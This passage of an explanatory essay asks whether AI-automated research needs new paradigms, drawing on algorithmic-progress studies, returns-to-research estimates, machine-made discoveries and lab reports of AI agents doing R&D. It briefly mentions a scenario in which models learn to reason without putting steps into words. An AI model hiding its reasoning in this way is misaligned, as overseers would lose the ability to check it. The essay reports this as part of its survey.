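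The Nobel Prize is also a poor guide to what a machine contributed, because the committee can honour only people and organisations. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared half of the 2024 chemistry prize for AlphaFold's predictions. In that case the record of contributions supports the committee's choice, since people had chosen the problem and designed the network.

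## Whether automated AI research needs new paradigms

AI companies now use their models to help develop the next ones. If AI progress comes mostly from many small improvements and more computing power, these systems could speed it up enormously without ever producing a new paradigm. If progress depends on rare new ideas, automated research might use up the small improvements and then stall.

### Small improvements or new ideas

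Anthropic has made the most direct case for small improvements, writing in *When AI builds itself* (mid-2026) that paradigm-shifting ideas "arrive years apart". In between, it says, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and it thinks Claude already excels at this. One of Anthropic's core convictions is that its improvements are compounding. In May 2026, co-founder Jack Clark put the chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at over 60%, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported. In September, chief executive Dario Amodei called for slower progress, partly because AI systems across the industry had begun to build the next generation, according to a Korean forum post, *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026).

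*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues published in 2025, includes both incremental progress and new ideas. In the scenario, AI agents first speed up ordinary research, and thousands of copies then help make breakthroughs, such as a way for models to reason without putting each step into words.

Other researchers think AI needs new approaches. Ilya Sutskever, who helped build AlexNet, calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and expects another age of research from 2026, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). Yann LeCun thinks language models lack a usable model of the physical world, and left Meta to build systems that learn one. François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles for testing AI, wants to combine neural networks with a search over programs.

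Richard Sutton is a more surprising member of this group, because supporters of scaling often cite his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, in which he argued that general methods that exploit more computation outperform others in the end. In 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that language models were a dead end because they imitate what people write instead of learning continually from experience. Patel (2025) argued in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that companies' spending on training environments that teach models to use web browsers or Excel would make little sense if a system that learns as people do were close.

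The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 people, mostly academics, for a 2025 report. About 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. The question was not about automating AI research, and respondents answered it before AI agents did much of that work.

Few of these critics claim that machines can't come up with the missing ideas. Automated research would stall only if progress needs new ideas and machines can't supply them, so it might not stall even if Sutskever is right about a new age of research.

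### Where past gains came from

Researchers often measure progress in algorithms by how much less computation a newer method needs to reach the same performance. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to identify the sources of that gain in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025).

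They trained small transformers, changed one component at a time, and measured how much computation each version needed to reach a fixed error. Most changes gave less than a twofold gain. They then trained transformers and LSTMs, the earlier recurrent networks, at a range of sizes. The transformer was about 8 times as efficient at a modest performance level and 29 times as efficient at a more demanding one. They extended these trends to 2023 training budgets to get the estimates below. Because the gains multiply, each share is a fraction of the logarithm of the total gain.

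| Source of the gain | Estimated gain at 2023 budgets | Share of progress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replacing the LSTM with the transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| A better balance of model size and training data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Changes whose benefit doesn't depend on scale | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | 3,360-fold | 100% |

On these figures, a system that only refined the methods of 2012 would have captured about an eighth of the progress. But the figures rely on a long extrapolation. Ho points out in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that the LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ operations, whereas a 2023 budget was about 10²². The total is also 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000 it was meant to explain.

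The second row is more a correction than a new idea. The early rule was to put most of a larger budget into a bigger model, but a 2022 study found that developers should increase the model and its training data equally. The early rule was wrong partly because its experiments were small and left out some of the models' parameters. Researchers corrected it by measuring carefully, and an automated system could plausibly have done the same.

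The evidence that progress needs large ideas rests mainly on the transformer, which people assembled mostly from known parts. Its advantage over the LSTM kept growing after 2017 without any further ideas, because the training budgets of notable models rose about fourfold a year. Gundlach and colleagues show how this growth can mislead. Suppose developers build ever larger models using the same mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network works on each token. The models' efficiency rises by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers.

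Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, found a larger role for small improvements. They trained small models with combinations of the public training recipes and datasets released between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12.0 times as efficient, and better recipes 3.7 times. The data gains came from collecting text across the whole web and filtering it better, for example with a classifier that predicts which pages will help a model. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt noted that automated researchers could find such improvements simply by testing them.

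The two studies differ partly because the period Patel and Han cover begins after the transformer was introduced. Their result fits Anthropic's picture of long stretches of refinement between rare large ideas. However, they warn against dismissing the work on recipes, since much of it made larger training runs possible by keeping them from breaking down or running out of memory. A measure of saved computation doesn't capture this benefit. They also think data quality may matter less for large models. Neither study includes reinforcement learning, which has produced much of the recent progress.

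### Forty-eight improvements of 10%

If an automated researcher found 48 improvements that each made training 10% more efficient, together they would make it about 97 times as efficient (1.1⁴⁸). That is more than the 77-fold advantage that Gundlach and colleagues estimate the transformer had over the LSTM at 2017 budgets.

But improvements overlap, so combining them gives less than the product of their separate gains. When Gundlach's group combined all the changes it had tested, efficiency rose 7.9-fold, not the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the separate gains. On a logarithmic scale, that is about two thirds of the expected gain. If the 48 improvements overlapped as much, their combined gain would be about 22-fold. Patel and Han's figures show a similar overlap. Their best data and recipe together gave 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, whereas multiplying the separate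 gains of 12.0-fold and 3.7-fold gives 44-fold.

The 97-fold figure also assumes that the last improvement is as easy to find as the first. The table instead assumes that the first takes a month and each later one takes a fixed percentage more work than the one before. It ignores overlap and compares a workforce of constant size with one made up entirely of AI researchers, where each 10% gain lets the company run 10% more of them on the same chips.

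| Extra work for each further improvement | Gain after 48 months, constant workforce | Time to find all 48, growing AI workforce |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 97-fold | 11 months |
| 5% | 11-fold | 20 months |
| 10% | 5.6-fold | 4 years |
| 20% | 3.1-fold | 59 years |

The turning point is at 10%, where the work gets harder exactly as fast as the workforce grows. Below that, each improvement arrives sooner than the last, and above it, each takes longer. Researchers who model this feedback loop summarise it in one number, the returns to research r. If doubling all the research done so far multiplies efficiency by 2ʳ, the loop accelerates when r is above 1. In this example,

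r = ln 1.1 / ln(1 + d),

where d is the extra work for each improvement. That makes r about 2 when d is 5%, exactly 1 at 10% and about 0.5 at 20%.

According to Epoch AI, published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. They assume that software becomes 3 times as efficient each year. Ho guesses about 10 times, with a plausible range from 2 to 50, and so thinks the estimates of r should be several times higher. But the estimates also credit researchers with gains that came from running old ideas on more computing power, which would make r look too high. Overall, Ho has come to think a runaway loop is less likely, though still possible.

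Data could be another limit if AI needs millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take years or decades to collect. *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, considers this objection and concludes that such shortages would slow the loop without stopping it from accelerating.

### What machines have contributed to AI

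The best candidate for a machine-made idea in AI research is a reinforcement learning rule that Junhyuk Oh, David Silver and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2025. A reinforcement learning program usually predicts how much reward will follow and then shifts towards actions that do better than predicted. People designed the standard rules for what to predict and how to learn from it. Oh and colleagues let a separate neural network decide much of this. As many agents used the rule to learn 57 Atari games, the researchers repeatedly adjusted it in whatever direction raised the agents' scores.

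The resulting rule beat human-designed rules, including MuZero's, and also did well on games not used in the search. The researchers had deliberately assigned no meaning to some of the agent's predictions. Under the finished rule, these predictions tended to change before important events such as a reward, and they carried information that the standard predictions lacked. This comes close to inventing a concept, although people chose the general form of the rule and the scores it had to raise. No leading laboratory seems to have announced that it trains its main language models this way.

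Google did adopt a more modest improvement found by AlphaEvolve, its program-search system. The change made one operation in the training of Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which cut total training time by about 1%. It would take about 460 improvements of 1% each to reach a 97-fold gain.

The AI Scientist, which Sakana AI developed with university researchers, covers more of the research process, from an idea to code, analysis, a manuscript and simulated peer review, as *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* describes. In 2025 its second version wrote three papers for a workshop at the ICLR conference. One scored high enough for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as planned. That paper reported that a training technique had failed to help, a useful finding but far from a new research direction.

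In April 2026, Anthropic's agents produced a larger gain on the question of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% matched the weak supervisor's own performance, and 100% matched the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and reached 97% after a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. But people had chosen the problem and the score, and the method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, according to Anthropic.

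That last failure may be common. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many software innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some methods look poor in small tests but would outperform the alternatives at large scale. An automated researcher that can run only small experiments would adopt some bad ideas and discard some good ones. This favours companies with the most computing power, and a search limited to small experiments might miss an advance as important as the transformer.

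### What the laboratories report

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for each day that a person in its research organisation worked. They wrote code, monitored training runs and gave technical help. Very little of their output was high-level planning, and people still chose the priorities. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

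Share of output is a poor measure of who does the thinking, because a research direction stated in one sentence may take thousands of lines of code to carry out. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much research AI performs, how well people oversee it and where computing power goes. Campbell (2026) reported in September, in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, that Claude leads 26% of the company's AI research and development.

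Anthropic also tested Claude's research judgement. It found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude only the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whose choice was better. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and the best model of April 2026 won 64%. The increase suggests that Claude's judgement is improving, but the test doesn't show that it is better than the researchers', because the company picked moments when they had chosen badly.

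The speedup in research is harder to estimate. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median estimate was that AI had raised their output about fourfold, though the company thought the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had good reason to distrust an earlier Anthropic survey, because its own research had shown how badly people estimate such gains. It also criticised the company for overlooking that research could speed up a lot before AI automates it fully.

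The closest outside look is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

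Research could still speed up a great deal even if Claude never learns to set directions well. Anthropic puts direction-setting at a single-digit percentage of the work. If it is 5% and AI did everything else instantly, research would go 20 times as fast. The actual speedup would be lower because experiments take time and computing power. The calculation also assumes that people keep finding directions worth pursuing, which the critics doubt. Anthropic accepts that more computing power and data might never produce good research judgement, in which case progress could require an architecture that replaces the transformer, but it considers this unlikely.

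### When small improvements add up

A long run of small improvements can also produce a new idea. Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, argued in an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues that self-play produces millions of "micro discoveries", each slightly improving the program's play, which eventually add up to something nobody knew. AlphaGo Zero, for example, rediscovered the corner sequences that Go players use, then replaced some of them with its own, which professionals now study.

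Language models are an example from AI research itself. GPT-3 had largely the same design as GPT-2, with more than 100 times as many parameters. It could often do a new task after seeing a few examples in its prompt, whereas earlier models had usually needed further training for each task. Many researchers then began working on prompts and general-purpose models. Scaling had changed which problems the field worked on, so it seems to qualify as a paradigm-level contribution even though hardly any of its steps contained a new concept.

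People still had to notice the change. The error that developers were reducing fell fairly smoothly as models grew, so a program that tracked only that number would have recorded GPT-3 as a further reduction. A system that tested each new model on a wide range of tasks could have detected the change, and that takes much less skill than inventing special relativity.

Incremental research may also show when a new paradigm is needed. Kuhn argued that only people who know precisely what to expect can recognize an anomaly, so detailed work within a paradigm helps bring about its replacement. Automated researchers could build such expectations quickly by mapping how existing methods behave across many tasks and scales. In AI, the anomaly might be an important ability that stops improving however much data and computing power developers add. In mid-2026 Anthropic wrote that every ability it could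 measure was still following the same upward curve.
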